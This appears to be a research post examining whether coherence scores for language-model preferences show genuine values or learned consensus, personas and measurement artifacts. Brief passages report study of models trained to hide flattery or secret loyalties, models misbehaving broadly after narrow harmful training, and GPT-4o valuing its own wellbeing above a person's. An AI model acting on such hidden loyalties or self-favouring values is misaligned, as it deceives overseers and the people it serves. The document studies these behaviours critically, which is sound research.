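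Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by arranging the options so that a consistent person has to change letters. If the money is Option A in one question and Option B in the next, a persona who wants the money should answer "A" and then "B", while a model copying its last answer should repeat "A". A cleaner method is to ask each question in a separate context containing the same life story, so that the model has no earlier answer to copy. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports a measure of this general kind, test–retest reliability. Its two models answered from life stories they had written to fit demographic profiles, and reliability was 48% of the human level in one model and 107% in the other. Neither model had a base version available, so the experiment doesn't show how stable a base model's personas are.

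### Specifying who is answering

If much of the variation in a base model's choices comes from uncertainty about who is answering, adding a biography to the prompt should reduce it. In the crowd example, fixing the persona completely would raise average confidence on the pair from 75% to about 93%, and different biographies would produce different rankings. If one noisy agent gave all the answers, a biography should make little difference. A fair comparison would also test unrelated text of the same length, because any longer prompt might make the choices more stable.

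Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) took this approach before ChatGPT's release, in *Out of One, Many*. They treated the output of GPT-3, which OpenAI first released as a base model, as many distributions of answers instead of one. They placed a short biography of a survey respondent before a question, such as how that person voted, and compared the model's answer with the respondent's. They also gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's answers and had it predict a twelfth. They argued that GPT-3's biases varied in detail with the demographic group in the prompt.

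Base models' answers vary somewhat even when the prompt states the persona's attitude directly. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, gave six base models and their post-trained versions unfinished first-person statements. In one, a speaker whose favourite colour is green says that they dislike people whose favourite colour is orange, then begins to give an opinion of them. The base models' continuations fitted the stated attitude nearly 80% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the post-trained models' did. Some of the remaining base-model texts probably expressed no opinion. Since every prompt stated the attitude, uncertainty about the persona can hardly explain the continuations that didn't fit it, so at least some of the variation in base models' answers seems to be noise.

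Results are mixed when persona descriptions leave more for the model to infer. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), three base models answered 59 questions about economic opinions in their own words, as members of groups such as Republicans, Democrats and Protestants. Another model assigned each answer to one of the survey's categories. Groups that differ more among real people also tended to differ more in the base models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.75. The differences between groups were about 70% as large as the human ones in the base models, and about twice as large in the post-trained versions.

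Forced choices give weaker results. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed persona statements before two-option questions and read the probabilities of "A" and "B" from base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models correctly predicted the direction of the difference between two groups in human surveys 54% to 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. The letter format may not be the only reason for the weaker results, because the models were smaller than most of those that Grief-Albert and colleagues used and the groups were different. But a coherence test uses the same format, so finding that a biography barely affects the letters doesn't show that the model has only one persona.

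Zhou and colleagues also found that a single trait had much less effect inside a full profile. In the base models, it kept only 2–10% of the effect it had on its own. A mixture could explain this, because a detailed profile already narrows down the respondent and leaves little for one more statement to change. Prompt length or the position of the statement could also explain it, and the experiment does not separate these possibilities. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) found that longer life stories brought answers closer to human ones, and that making each story consistent cut the distance from human answers by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones. This suggests short or contradictory biographies leave considerable doubt about who is speaking.

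These studies measured opinions, mostly by comparing them with people's, and did not test whether each persona had a coherent ranking. A more direct test would give a base model many life stories and, after each one, ask about all three pairs of X, Y and Z in separate contexts. In the equal-weight example from the voting paradox, if a randomly chosen persona answers each question, the three answers form a cycle a third of the time. If each life story reliably fixes one persona, answers given after the same story should form no cycles, and mixing answers from different stories should bring the rate back to a third. If the cycles came from noise in one agent's answers instead, keeping the same story would not reduce them.

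## Why a ranking learned from human text can pass the tests

Personas lower a model's coherence scores when they disagree, but they would agree on many pairs of outcomes. For example, nearly everyone who writes about cancer would prefer a cure to a ceramic mug. When all the personas share a ranking, it makes little difference which one answers. Their pooled choices then fit one utility function and look just like those of a single consistent agent.

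The argument that such a model need not want anything has four steps:

1. People broadly agree about how good or bad many outcomes are.
2. A model trained to predict what people write learns this ranking, and reproduces it when asked to choose.
3. Choices that follow a ranking contain no cycles, and fitted utilities predict them well.
4. A model can therefore get a high coherence score without wanting any of the outcomes.

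Step 3 follows from the definitions if the model applies the ranking fairly reliably. Step 1 is a safe assumption for the cure and the mug, but not for the kayak and the horse. The training text does not have to contain the comparisons. Few people have compared a kayak with a new species in the Amazon, but a rough estimate of how warmly people write about each is enough for a model to rank them.

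Step 2 is an empirical claim, and the evidence for base models is mixed. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the spread of human answers in 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored only 15.9, but the argument doesn't require a close match. If 90% of people choose the cure and a model gives it a probability of 60%, the model favours the majority's choice but scores only about 25 on that question. *SimBench* also calculates base models' scores from the probabilities they give to answer letters, so a bias towards "A" would lower the scores.

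Models can learn a majority view from mixed opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on answers to survey questions that divide groups such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each side's share of the answers. On the questions covered in training, the models favoured the more common side more strongly than its share of the answers. They also favoured that side, though less strongly, on questions the training did not cover. However, the training used question-and-answer pairs, and ordinary web text may not have the same effect.

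Some fitted utilities are hard to explain as consensus. Mazeika and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Most authors probably hold neither view, so these preferences would have to come from something less direct, such as the contexts in which different countries appear in text, or post-training. But GPT-4o also discounts delayed payments in a typically human way. The value it gives a payment falls steeply over short delays and then levels off, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting, and more capable models tend to fit this curve more closely. A good imitator of people would acquire this pattern, but there is no obvious reason for an agent with values of its own to share it.

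### Any familiar ordering will do

Suppose a researcher asks a language model which of two cities has more people, and the model's estimate of each population is typically off by about 20%. If the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, the answers follow a Thurstonian model exactly, with the logarithm of the population as each city's mean utility. The language model would choose a city of 700,000 over one of 650,000 about 60% of the time, and a city of eight million over either almost always. With enough answers per pair, the fitted utilities would predict new choices well, but nobody would conclude that the language model prefers large cities.

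A good fit therefore shows that the choices follow an ordering, but not what the ordering represents. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures to Gemma 4 31B's choices and found only one component for city populations and only one for moral dilemmas, so the number of components did not distinguish a factual ordering from a moral one. Their transitivity test still found more inconsistency in both sets of choices than one noisy ranking should produce. A model that parrots an orderly source will also make orderly choices. This weakens the argument of Mazeika and colleagues, who contrast coherent values with "parroting" the biases of the training data and treat structure in the choices as evidence against parroting.

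### Why capability does not settle the matter

More capable models also predict such orderings better, so the correlation between coherence and MMLU scores fits both readings. Hu and colleagues compared how well eight models predicted human answers with their scores on other tests. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and only 0.48 with competition mathematics. Larger models also predicted human answers better, among both base and post-trained models. If coherence comes from predicting what people would say, it should also correlate more strongly with tests of broad knowledge than with tests of mathematics.

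Even when a trade-off between conflicting goals has no correct answer, there is a fact about what most people would choose, and a knowledgeable model can get that fact right. This weakens the support that a point from Buchanan and Foster seems to give the preference reading. They note that such trade-offs, unlike factual questions, have no correct answer, so a model can reason well and still have no stable preferences. If capability alone does not make choices coherent, perhaps the coherence comes from the model's own values.

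Agreement between models could also reflect either similar values or similar training data. Wang and colleagues found a median rank correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of assistants in their preferences over types of question. They argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. For example, models prefer the shorter version of a task more often when the task is tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it is creative. This is weak evidence against a learned ranking, because human writing contains many complaints about tedious work.

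Another of their findings is harder to explain this way. The researchers let the models write about anything, then turned the results into questions that would prompt similar writing. Almost all the models preferred these questions to any category of question that people had asked. No obvious human consensus favours these questions, although a model's usual sort of text may simply be the most natural for it to continue. All 20 models were assistants, so we can't tell whether base models would do the same.

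### How much easy pairs could contribute

The outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used range from receiving $10 to a devastating asteroid impact, so many of the random test pairs must be easy. A hypothetical chooser can be used to estimate how much easy pairs could add to a score. It sorts the 500 outcomes into a few tiers, such as terrible, bad, neutral, good and wonderful. It always picks the outcome in the higher tier, and flips a coin when two outcomes share a tier. Fitted utilities would predict its choices between tiers perfectly and its choices within tiers half the time.

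The table gives our calculations for random pairs with 20 answers each, breaking ten–ten ties at random.

| Tiers | Pairs in different tiers | Utility-model accuracy | Average confidence | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal tiers | 50% | 75% | 79% | 6.2% |
| Three equal tiers | 67% | 83% | 86% | 2.7% |
| Five tiers holding 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% of outcomes | 67% | 83% | 86% | 3.5% |
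| Five equal tiers | 80% | 90% | 92% | 1.0% |
| Ten equal tiers | 90% | 95% | 96% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.0%, or 42 points above chance. Sorting outcomes on a five-point scale would score 33 points above chance if half the outcomes were neutral, and 40 if the five tiers were equal in size. Coarse agreement about what is good and bad could therefore account for roughly 80% to 95% of GPT-4o's margin over chance. Its average confidence of 90.3% is also in the range of the five-tier choosers, but this comparison is rougher because the published average seems to include pairs that the researchers selected for being close.

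GPT-4o could still have more than five tiers, and even a five-tier ranking could be a preference. But overall accuracy barely tests for a ranking finer than five tiers. Researchers could ask people to rate each outcome from 1 to 5 and report a model's accuracy separately for pairs with the same rating. The tiered chooser would get 50% on those pairs, so any higher figure would have to come from a finer ranking.

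Models can score high even when the list doesn't mix trivial goods with catastrophes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used separate lists for religion, animals, countries and policy, and accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 94.4% across seven post-trained models. Still, a list of animals can contain easy pairs too, and a chooser that only sorted items into ten equal-sized tiers would do about as well.

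### People learn their values too

A defender of the preference reading can accept all of this and reply that people also learn their values from others. If a child picks up a love of football from her parents, nobody concludes that she is only predicting what fans would say. We agree that a preference can be real even if it was learned. The four-step argument shows only that a high score doesn't settle whether a model has preferences.

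The child's love of football is a preference because it affects what she does. She watches matches when nobody is asking her about football, and gives up other things to play. She can also predict that her friend would rather play tennis, even if she wouldn't choose it herself. To count as a preference, a model's ranking would similarly need to guide its choices in contexts that look nothing like a questionnaire, and be separable from its knowledge of what other people want.

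Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, draw a related distinction inside the network. A model might represent an ice cream as cold, which is descriptive, or as good, which is evaluative. They fitted utilities to the choices two post-trained models made between tasks, and trained linear probes to predict those utilities from the models' internal activity. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into numbers representing its content. The encoder's probe also predicted the utilities, though less well, so much of the ranking could be predicted from the content of the tasks alone.

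They then instructed one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, to play an evil character. The probe on Gemma had rated harmless tasks above harmful ones, but under this instruction it reversed its ratings. The encoder's probe, given the same conversations, kept rating harmless tasks higher. This suggests that Gemma's activity reflects how much the current character likes a task, as well as what the task is. However, the contrast is imperfect, because the encoder's probe did reverse its ratings of true and false statements when the prompt included an instruction to lie. Since the Gemma probe's ratings change with the character, they are better evidence of a preference in the persona than in the network.

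### Whose ranking is it?

If a base model's ranking comes from human text, it should resemble the views of some human population. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, looked for one by giving nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls and comparing the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their similarity score is 1 when a model and a group have identical distributions of answers, and it is lower the further the model's answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the group's.

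The four models that Santurkar and colleagues classed as base were most similar to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The differences between groups were small. OpenAI's base model davinci had a similarity score of 0.801 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 for those earning $100,000 or more, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708. The tuned model matched both groups worse because it typically put over 99% of its probability on one answer. Santurkar and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not regard the models as having opinions of their own.

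These models are now several years old. The result for base models also has a simpler explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that models whose answers are nearly uniform will seem to represent whichever group's answers are closest to uniform. Suppose a question has four ordered answers, and one group splits 30–30–20–20 while another splits 70–20–5–5. A model that picks answers uniformly at random has a similarity of 0.93 to the first group and 0.65 to the second, although it has learned nothing about either.

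Newer work finds more human-like structure in base models' answers when the models can answer in their own words. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study of economic opinions, base models' answers were closer to people's than a uniform distribution was in 20 of 21 comparisons on a measure that gives credit for near misses, but in only 11 on a stricter measure. The post-trained versions were further from people than their base models in every comparison.

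However, post-training seems to help where people agree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit disappeared when disagreement reached the equivalent of a 76–24 split between two options, and tuning made predictions worse on the most divided questions. The method may explain some of this, since the tuned models stated percentages, while the researchers took the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters. Still, an assistant may score higher on coherence than its base model partly because it is better at expressing a consensus that both have learned.

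The population may also include other models. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on another model's answers to ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions, took on some of that model's leanings. Synthetic text in pretraining data could therefore pass on an assistant's ranking of outcomes even if the text never mentions those outcomes.

Comparing a base model's utilities with people's would require asking people about the same outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues compare an assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a citizen assembly simulated by language models. They report that the assistant initially agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of choices, but this figure does not measure how well it matches real people.

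### A three-way control

We suggest scoring the same model on three sets of questions in the same format:

- Own choices, with wording such as "Given the choice, I would take".
- Predicted choices, with wording such as "Given the choice, most people would take".
- A factual ordering, such as which of two cities has more people.

The factual items should include about the same share of easy pairs as the outcomes do. Where possible, it would be better to use a fact about the outcomes themselves, such as which costs more or affects more people. The researcher would report the usual scores for each set, and how closely the utilities from the model's own choices agree with those from the predicted choices.

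| Own choices | Predicted choices | Factual ordering | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Coherent, with the same ranking | Coherent | A learned consensus is enough to explain the score |
| Coherent | Coherent, with a different ranking | Coherent | The model's idea of a typical person does not explain its choices |
| Incoherent | Coherent | Coherent | The model knows a ranking but does not choose by it |
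| Incoherent | Incoherent | Coherent | The format works, but the model has no stable ranking of these outcomes |
| Incoherent | Incoherent | Incoherent | The model probably cannot use the format |

The ranking fitted to the model's own choices and the one fitted to its predictions of people's choices will agree about most pairs, so the informative pairs are the held-out ones on which the rankings disagree. If both sets of choices reflect a single ranking with equal noise, the model's own choices on these pairs should match the own-choice ranking about half the time. A rate of 80% would suggest that what the model picks differs consistently from what it expects people to pick.

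Equal noise is a doubtful assumption for base models. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked base models to state the distribution of people's answers directly, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model did slightly worse than a uniform guess, although its own answers, taken together, were fairly close to people's. If the predicted choices are noisier, the rate will exceed half even with only one ranking. Using fewer answers per pair for the model's own choices, until both sets of utilities are equally accurate, would reduce this problem.

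The model could have a preference even if both sets produce the same ranking, because a person with ordinary tastes would also give that result. A different ranking would not establish a preference either, since the people who write "I" on web pages are not typical. Researchers could check this by changing "most people" to "most people who post online". If the difference disappears, the model was probably answering as someone who posts online.

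## What has been measured on base checkpoints

Ajayi and colleagues gave GLM-4.5 Base the same coherence test as fifteen configurations of post-trained models. On their main measure, strict monotonicity, it scored 10.1%, the lowest result in the study. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a post-trained model from the same family, scored 79.5% when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. Post-training may explain some of this gap, but much of it could come from differences in how the researchers read the two models' choices. The base model also did well on some of the study's other measures.

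### The ladder test

The test is based on the idea that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues used, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by varying one property. They call the seven versions a ladder. In one ladder, step 4 is the original outcome, in which a human is happy for ten minutes. On step 1 the person feels only a flicker of contentment, and on step 7 they are happier than they have ever been.

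Another assistant, GPT-5.5, then checked 146 ladders in three ways. It compared the steps of each ladder with one another, sorted the seven versions after they were shuffled, and looked for steps that changed something besides the intended property. The researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed all three checks. The last check was lenient, because the researchers counted inconclusive results as passes. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed it cleanly, while 115 were inconclusive and 22 failed.

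Each model then compared every version of each outcome with the same 30 outcomes from outside the ladder, such as saving one alligator from death. Every pair had 20 trials, ten in each order. One ladder and one outside outcome together give a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. Strict monotonicity is the share of curves in which the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

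The study also reports three more forgiving measures:

- Isotonic R² is the share of the variation in a curve's win rates that the best-fitting steadily rising or steadily falling curve explains.
- The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks whether the win rate tends to rise with the step number by more than chance would explain.
- Held-out AUC measures how well the step number and the outside outcome predict choices on pairs left out of the fit. It is the chance that a trial in which the model picked the ladder option had a higher predicted probability than a trial in which it did not. For comparison, the researchers repeated the calculation with the step numbers shuffled.

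| Model | Strict monotonicity | Isotonic R² | Curves with a rising trend | Held-out AUC | AUC with steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | 0.964 | 87.4% | 0.794 | 0.592 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, no reasoning | 79.5% | 0.957 | 79.1% | 0.942 | 0.698 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning | 70.7% | 0.955 | 75.8% | 0.952 | 0.693 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 0.955 | 58.0% | 0.961 | 0.757 |
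| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.0% | 0.893 | 81.5% | 0.857 | 0.610 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% | 0.854 | 0.615 |

The base model clearly responds to how good an outcome is. It has a significant rising trend in more curves than any other model in the table. At least 77% of its curves have such a trend but still fail strict monotonicity. Its AUC is the lowest, but shuffling the steps lowers it by 0.20, almost exactly as much as for Claude Opus 4.6. The step number therefore adds about the same amount to the prediction for both models.

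AUC can also be low simply because a model's choices are close to even. Suppose a model picks the ladder option 70% of the time against half of the outside outcomes and 30% of the time against the rest. Even predicting its choices from these exact rates would give an AUC of only 0.70.

The supplement describes the base model's trend as strong but "wrongly-directed", which would mean that better versions won less often. This is hard to reconcile with the results table. As the supplement defines it, the trend test counts only rising curves, so at most 12.6% of the base model's curves can fall steadily.

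### Why a good curve can fail and a flat one can pass

Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a single small dip is enough for a curve to fail the strict monotonicity test. Completely flat curves also easily pass it. The following examples are our own.

| Win rates from step 1 to step 7 | Passes? | Significant rising trend? |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | Yes | No |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | Yes | No |
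| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 30%, 35%, 45%, 55%, 50%, 60%, 70% | No | Yes |

The last curve fails because of one answer out of 20 on step 5, although its isotonic R² is 0.99. The first curve comes from a model that always picks the ladder option, perhaps because the outside outcome is trivial. A model that answers "A" to everything would produce the second curve and score 100% on strict monotonicity regardless of the options, while a model that flipped a coin for each answer would score about 0.2%. A high score therefore counts as evidence of coherence only when a second measure supports it.

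Flat curves raise some of the published scores. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of its curves but had a rising trend in only 58.0%, so at least 22% passed without a significant trend. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat.

However, flat curves can't explain all of GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score. Without reasoning, 79.5% of its curves passed, meaning they never dipped, and 79.1% rose significantly, so at least 58.6% did both. At most 10.1% of the base model's curves did both, a gap of at least 48 percentage points.

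### Two ways of reading the choices

A larger problem is that the researchers measured the two models' choices differently. The hybrid wrote its answers at temperature 0, so it always gave the most probable letter. Asking it the same question ten times with the options in the same order should then produce nearly the same answer each time, so most of its win rates should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. For the base model, the researchers read the log-probabilities of the answers.

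A network with no position bias might have log-odds of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.7 of choosing the ladder option on the seven steps. Its win rates, calculated from the exact probabilities, are 73%, 75%, 79%, 77%, 80%, 82% and 85%, and the curve fails. But at temperature 0 the same network picks the ladder option every time, so the curve passes.

The paper does not explain how it turned the base model's log-probabilities into 20 trials, but if the trend test is right, the published figures imply that the model's win rates were more finely graded than 0%, 50% and 100%. If they had also been limited to those three values, any curve that neither rose nor fell steadily would have an isotonic R² of at most 0.917. Only 10.1% of the base model's curves passed, and at most 12.6% can have fallen steadily, so the average R² could not have been above about 0.94. The reported average is 0.964.

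The base model's percentages may have been exact probabilities, so that a dip of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to fail a curve. Or the researchers may have drawn 20 answers at random with those probabilities, and random sampling would then add more dips. A true rise from 50% to 55% would look like a fall nearly a third of the time, and each curve has six steps where this kind of error could occur. Either way, the test was harder for the base model than for the hybrid.

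The supplement defines two measures that would help separate real dips from noise, but the results tables include neither. One estimates how often a curve would pass if the trials were run again, and the other counts only statistically significant dips.

A dip in the win rate is not necessarily a cycle either. In a slide presentation, Ajayi and colleagues explain the test with a case in which step 4 beats step 3, step 3 beats the outside outcome, and the outside outcome beats step 4. That is a cycle, but it requires the win rate against the outside outcome to fall from above 50% at step 3 to below 50% at step 4. If the rate falls from 85% to 80%, both versions still beat the outside outcome, and the majority choices form a consistent ranking. The dip may still violate strong stochastic transitivity, since a version that nearly always beats step 3 should do at least as well as step 3 against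 everything else.

Even that conclusion depends on which step the model chooses when it compares the two directly. The post-trained models chose the better version in 91% to 99% of these comparisons, so their dips seem to conflict with their direct choices. GLM-4.5 Base has no such figure because suitable processors were unavailable at the time. We therefore do not know whether its dips conflict with its direct choices, or whether it would often choose step 3 over step 4 there too.

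### Does the low score point to many personas?

In the slides, Ajayi and colleagues treat GLM-4.5 Base's low score as strong evidence for a form of the simulator view, in which a base model combines many potential characters and post-training selects among them. We think the score offers little support for that view and may count against its simplest version.

Suppose that every persona is coherent, so that its own win rate never falls as the ladder option improves. If the personas have fixed weights, the base model's win rate on step t is

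P(t) = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(t)

A weighted average of curves that never fall can't fall either. For example, an animal lover might choose the person's happiness over the alligator 5% of the time on step 1 and 20% on step 7, while someone less fond of alligators might go from 60% to 95%. An equal mixture of the two goes from 32.5% to 57.5% and never falls between those steps. If the researchers used exact probabilities, a fixed mixture of coherent personas should score 100%, not 10%.

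Mixing personas can produce cycles only if the personas rank the options differently. They could quite plausibly disagree about which versions are better on the 29 ladders about US politics and policy, but the better version is rarely in dispute on the 37 ladders about personal finances, human well-being, personal accomplishments, or life and species. The base model passed on about 303 of its 3,000 curves. Even if all of those passes were among the 1,110 curves from these 37 ladders, it would have failed on 73% of that group.

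A defender of the persona view could reply that the personas' weights may shift with the wording, which varies a lot between steps. In the happiness ladder, the original outcome on step 4 is seven words long, while those on steps 3, 5 and 7 have 22, 29 and 41 words. The seven-word sentence could come from a questionnaire, and the longest, with its tears and irrepressible smile, could come from a novel. If the novelistic wording brings in different personas, the win rate could dip even though each persona is coherent.

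This is possible, but a network that reacted only to length or style would produce the same dips. They also appear in a post-trained model. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared this ladder with saving the alligator, its win rate fell from step 3 to step 4 and again from step 6 to step 7. The first fall comes where the description shrinks from 22 words to seven. One curve isn't proof, but it would be easy to check whether dips cluster around step 4 across all 100 ladders, since that is always the step that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write.

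The persona view would gain support if describing one persona in the prompt removed most of the dips and an unrelated text of the same length did not. Ajayi and colleagues did not run this test. They also tested only one base model, whose mid-training may have included instruction data. Even if the interpretation of their result were clear, it would be limited evidence about base models in general.

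### Differences between subjects

The differences between subjects grow when models reason before answering. Across the seven configurations with reasoning, strict monotonicity averaged 39% for personal freedom and 89% for life and species, compared with 38% and 68% without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on every curve about life and species but only 47% of those about religion.

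We don't think such differences rule out noise as the explanation. Ajayi and colleagues argue that they do, since noise would affect all subjects equally, but noise causes dips mainly where a choice is close. If saving a species always beats a modest sum of money, the curve stays at 100% whatever the noise, and it passes. A subject whose outcomes nearly always win or nearly always lose will therefore score well under this measure, even if the model's preferences within it are no more orderly than in other subjects.

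Some subjects also have so few ladders that a single curve can noticeably change a score. Religion has only one ladder, which gives each model 30 curves. When GPT-5.4 reasoned first, its religion score rose from 7% to 10% because it passed on one more curve.

### The same base model with different post-training

Nutter and colleagues report μ-decisiveness, the average strength of the fitted preferences, for several post-trained models that share a base checkpoint.

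The released version of Qwen3-14B scored 65.3 out of 100. Nutter and colleagues also trained their own assistant from Qwen3-14B-Base. They first used about 27 million tokens of web text, mostly to match the training of another model in the experiment, and then 200,000 examples of instruction-following conversations, science and software engineering. This assistant scored 17.6, averaged over two training runs. Under its fitted utilities, the favoured option in a pair had an average chance of about 59% of being chosen, compared with 83% for the released model.

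Both models started from the same base checkpoint, and 27 million tokens is very little extra pretraining, so most of the 48-point gap must come from the released model's far more extensive post-training. This is good evidence that a coherence score depends heavily on post-training. One round of instruction tuning on a base model was not enough to produce a high score.

The base model's own score could be lower or higher than 17.6, because the training could have raised or lowered it. The gap also doesn't show that the longer post-training created new preferences. The smaller assistant scored 45% on a standard test of instruction following, while the released model scored about 82% in the paper's other experiments, and a model that follows instructions less reliably may express the same ranking less clearly.

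The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct and Think models allow a similar comparison. Both come from the same mid-trained checkpoint, but Think learned to write out long reasoning before it answers. Instruct scored 61.3 and Think scored 33.2. Think is not generally weaker, since it did better than Instruct on tests of broad knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, though it did worse on a set of graduate-level science questions.

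Reasoning training may have weakened the model's preferences, but the test may also suit the Think model badly. Nutter and colleagues read the probabilities of the answers at the next token, which is where this model would normally begin to reason. They noticed a similar problem when they measured beliefs. The Think model gave real people and things, such as Marie Curie and penicillin, an average probability of only 77% of being real, against 94% for Instruct. They suspect that the chat format and the thinking tokens are responsible, and for these belief measurements they compare versions of the Think model only with each other. We would treat the Think model's score of 33.2 with the same caution.

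Position bias may also lower some of these scores. Nutter and colleagues say they randomised the order of the options. Unlike asking each question in both orders and averaging, this leaves any habit of choosing one letter as noise in the fit. For an instruction-tuned 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, they report a μ-decisiveness of 62, a "raw" value of 98.2 and an order consistency of 69.8%. If the raw value describes the answers before the fit, as the name suggests, the model was almost certain of nearly every answer but changed about three in ten of them when the options were swapped. Much of the drop from 98 to 62 could then be due to position bias rather than weak preferences.

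None of these scores comes from an unmodified base checkpoint. In a table for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the column headed "base", with a μ-decisiveness of 67.7, is for the released instruct model before the researchers trained it further, according to the caption.

### Further training can lower the score

Post-training can lower coherence scores. Arcadia Alignment tested three groups of models that other researchers had trained to behave in unusual ways. The first group plays a character, such as a poetic or loving one. The second hides a behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty. The third was trained on narrowly harmful data and then misbehaved more widely. Almost all of these models had a lower μ-decisiveness than the models they came from. The note calls the original models "base models", but they are ordinary assistants, so the drop is between two post-trained models.

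General knowledge held up much better than preference coherence, which suggests that the training did more than make the models less capable. But other changes could have interfered with the test. One of the hidden-behaviour models, built on Qwen3-14B, used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. In a comment on the note, a researcher who had worked on these models said the team had trained the Qwen versions without reasoning and with a new chat template, which probably accounts for the damage. A mismatch between templates might also disturb a model's answers to forced choices.

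A second commenter thought μ-decisiveness might point to something real but found the other evidence of damage to the models quite weak. For example, a model trained to be poetic can be expected to follow precise instructions less well. On this view, the training worked as intended, and the models are worse assistants because nobody was trying to make them good ones. The coherence score could have a similar explanation, since a model that has taken on a strong new character may not yet have settled views on topics such as kayaks and interest rates.

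The hidden-behaviour models are relevant here because the first stage of their training resembles pretraining. In that stage, they learned to predict the text of thousands of invented documents, many about a fictional AI model. When the prompts were not about that model, 15.2% of 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions still mentioned it or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% were unrelated to the prompt's topic.

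This suggests that document training may have lowered the assistants' coherence scores by making the assistants behave more like text predictors again. If so, a true base model should also score low. This explanation is speculative, and it can't account for all the declines, because scores also fell in the other two groups, whose models trained mostly on conversations.

### What happens when the base model learns the documents

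Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on invented documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model. They call this grafting and compare it with the usual method of training the post-trained model on the documents.

In one experiment with Qwen3-14B, the documents described false events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. The usual method lowered μ-decisiveness from 65.3 to 30.6, averaged over five false claims, while grafting lowered it only to 60.1. The grafted models believed the claims somewhat less firmly, but this does not explain the advantage of grafting. Models from an earlier point in the usual training, which believed the claims about as firmly as the grafted models, had a μ-decisiveness of 33.1.

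The results for Olmo 3 are more striking but harder to interpret. On the final Instruct model, the score was 63.4 after grafting, slightly above the original 61.3, while training at any later stage lowered it to between 31.9 and 44.2. But when the grafted model answered freely, it never treated the fictional developer and its AI model as real, whereas the model trained on the documents in the usual way did so 90% of the time. The graft may have preserved the score partly because it had little effect on the model.

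Nutter and colleagues suggest that the usual method interferes with the post-training that "gave the model its coherence". The experiments support the claim of interference. The same documents lower the score more when a model learns them after post-training, so the score must depend on something that post-training put into the weights and that later training can disturb. The experiments don't show that this something is coherence. Post-training could have added the preferences themselves or a reliable way to turn an existing ranking into a letter, and damage to either would lower μ-decisiveness.

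### What the gaps can be attributed to

The difference between GLM-4.5 Base and GLM-4.5 Hybrid comes from both post-training and the way the researchers read the answers. The ladders may also favour assistants a little, since one assistant wrote most of the text and another decided which ladders to keep. We can't tell from the published scores how much each contributed. The base model's rising trends do rule out the possibility that it could not use the question format at all.

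Researchers could separate the first two causes with little compute. If they kept the base model's log-probabilities, they could take the more probable letter in each order and recalculate strict monotonicity without running the model again. The base model's win rates would then be as coarse as the hybrid's. Alternatively, they could read the hybrid's log-probabilities, since its weights are public. If either method nearly eliminated the gap, post-training would explain little of it. They would also need to report the share of rising curves, because a base model that always answered "A" would pass on every curve once its answers were reduced to single letters.

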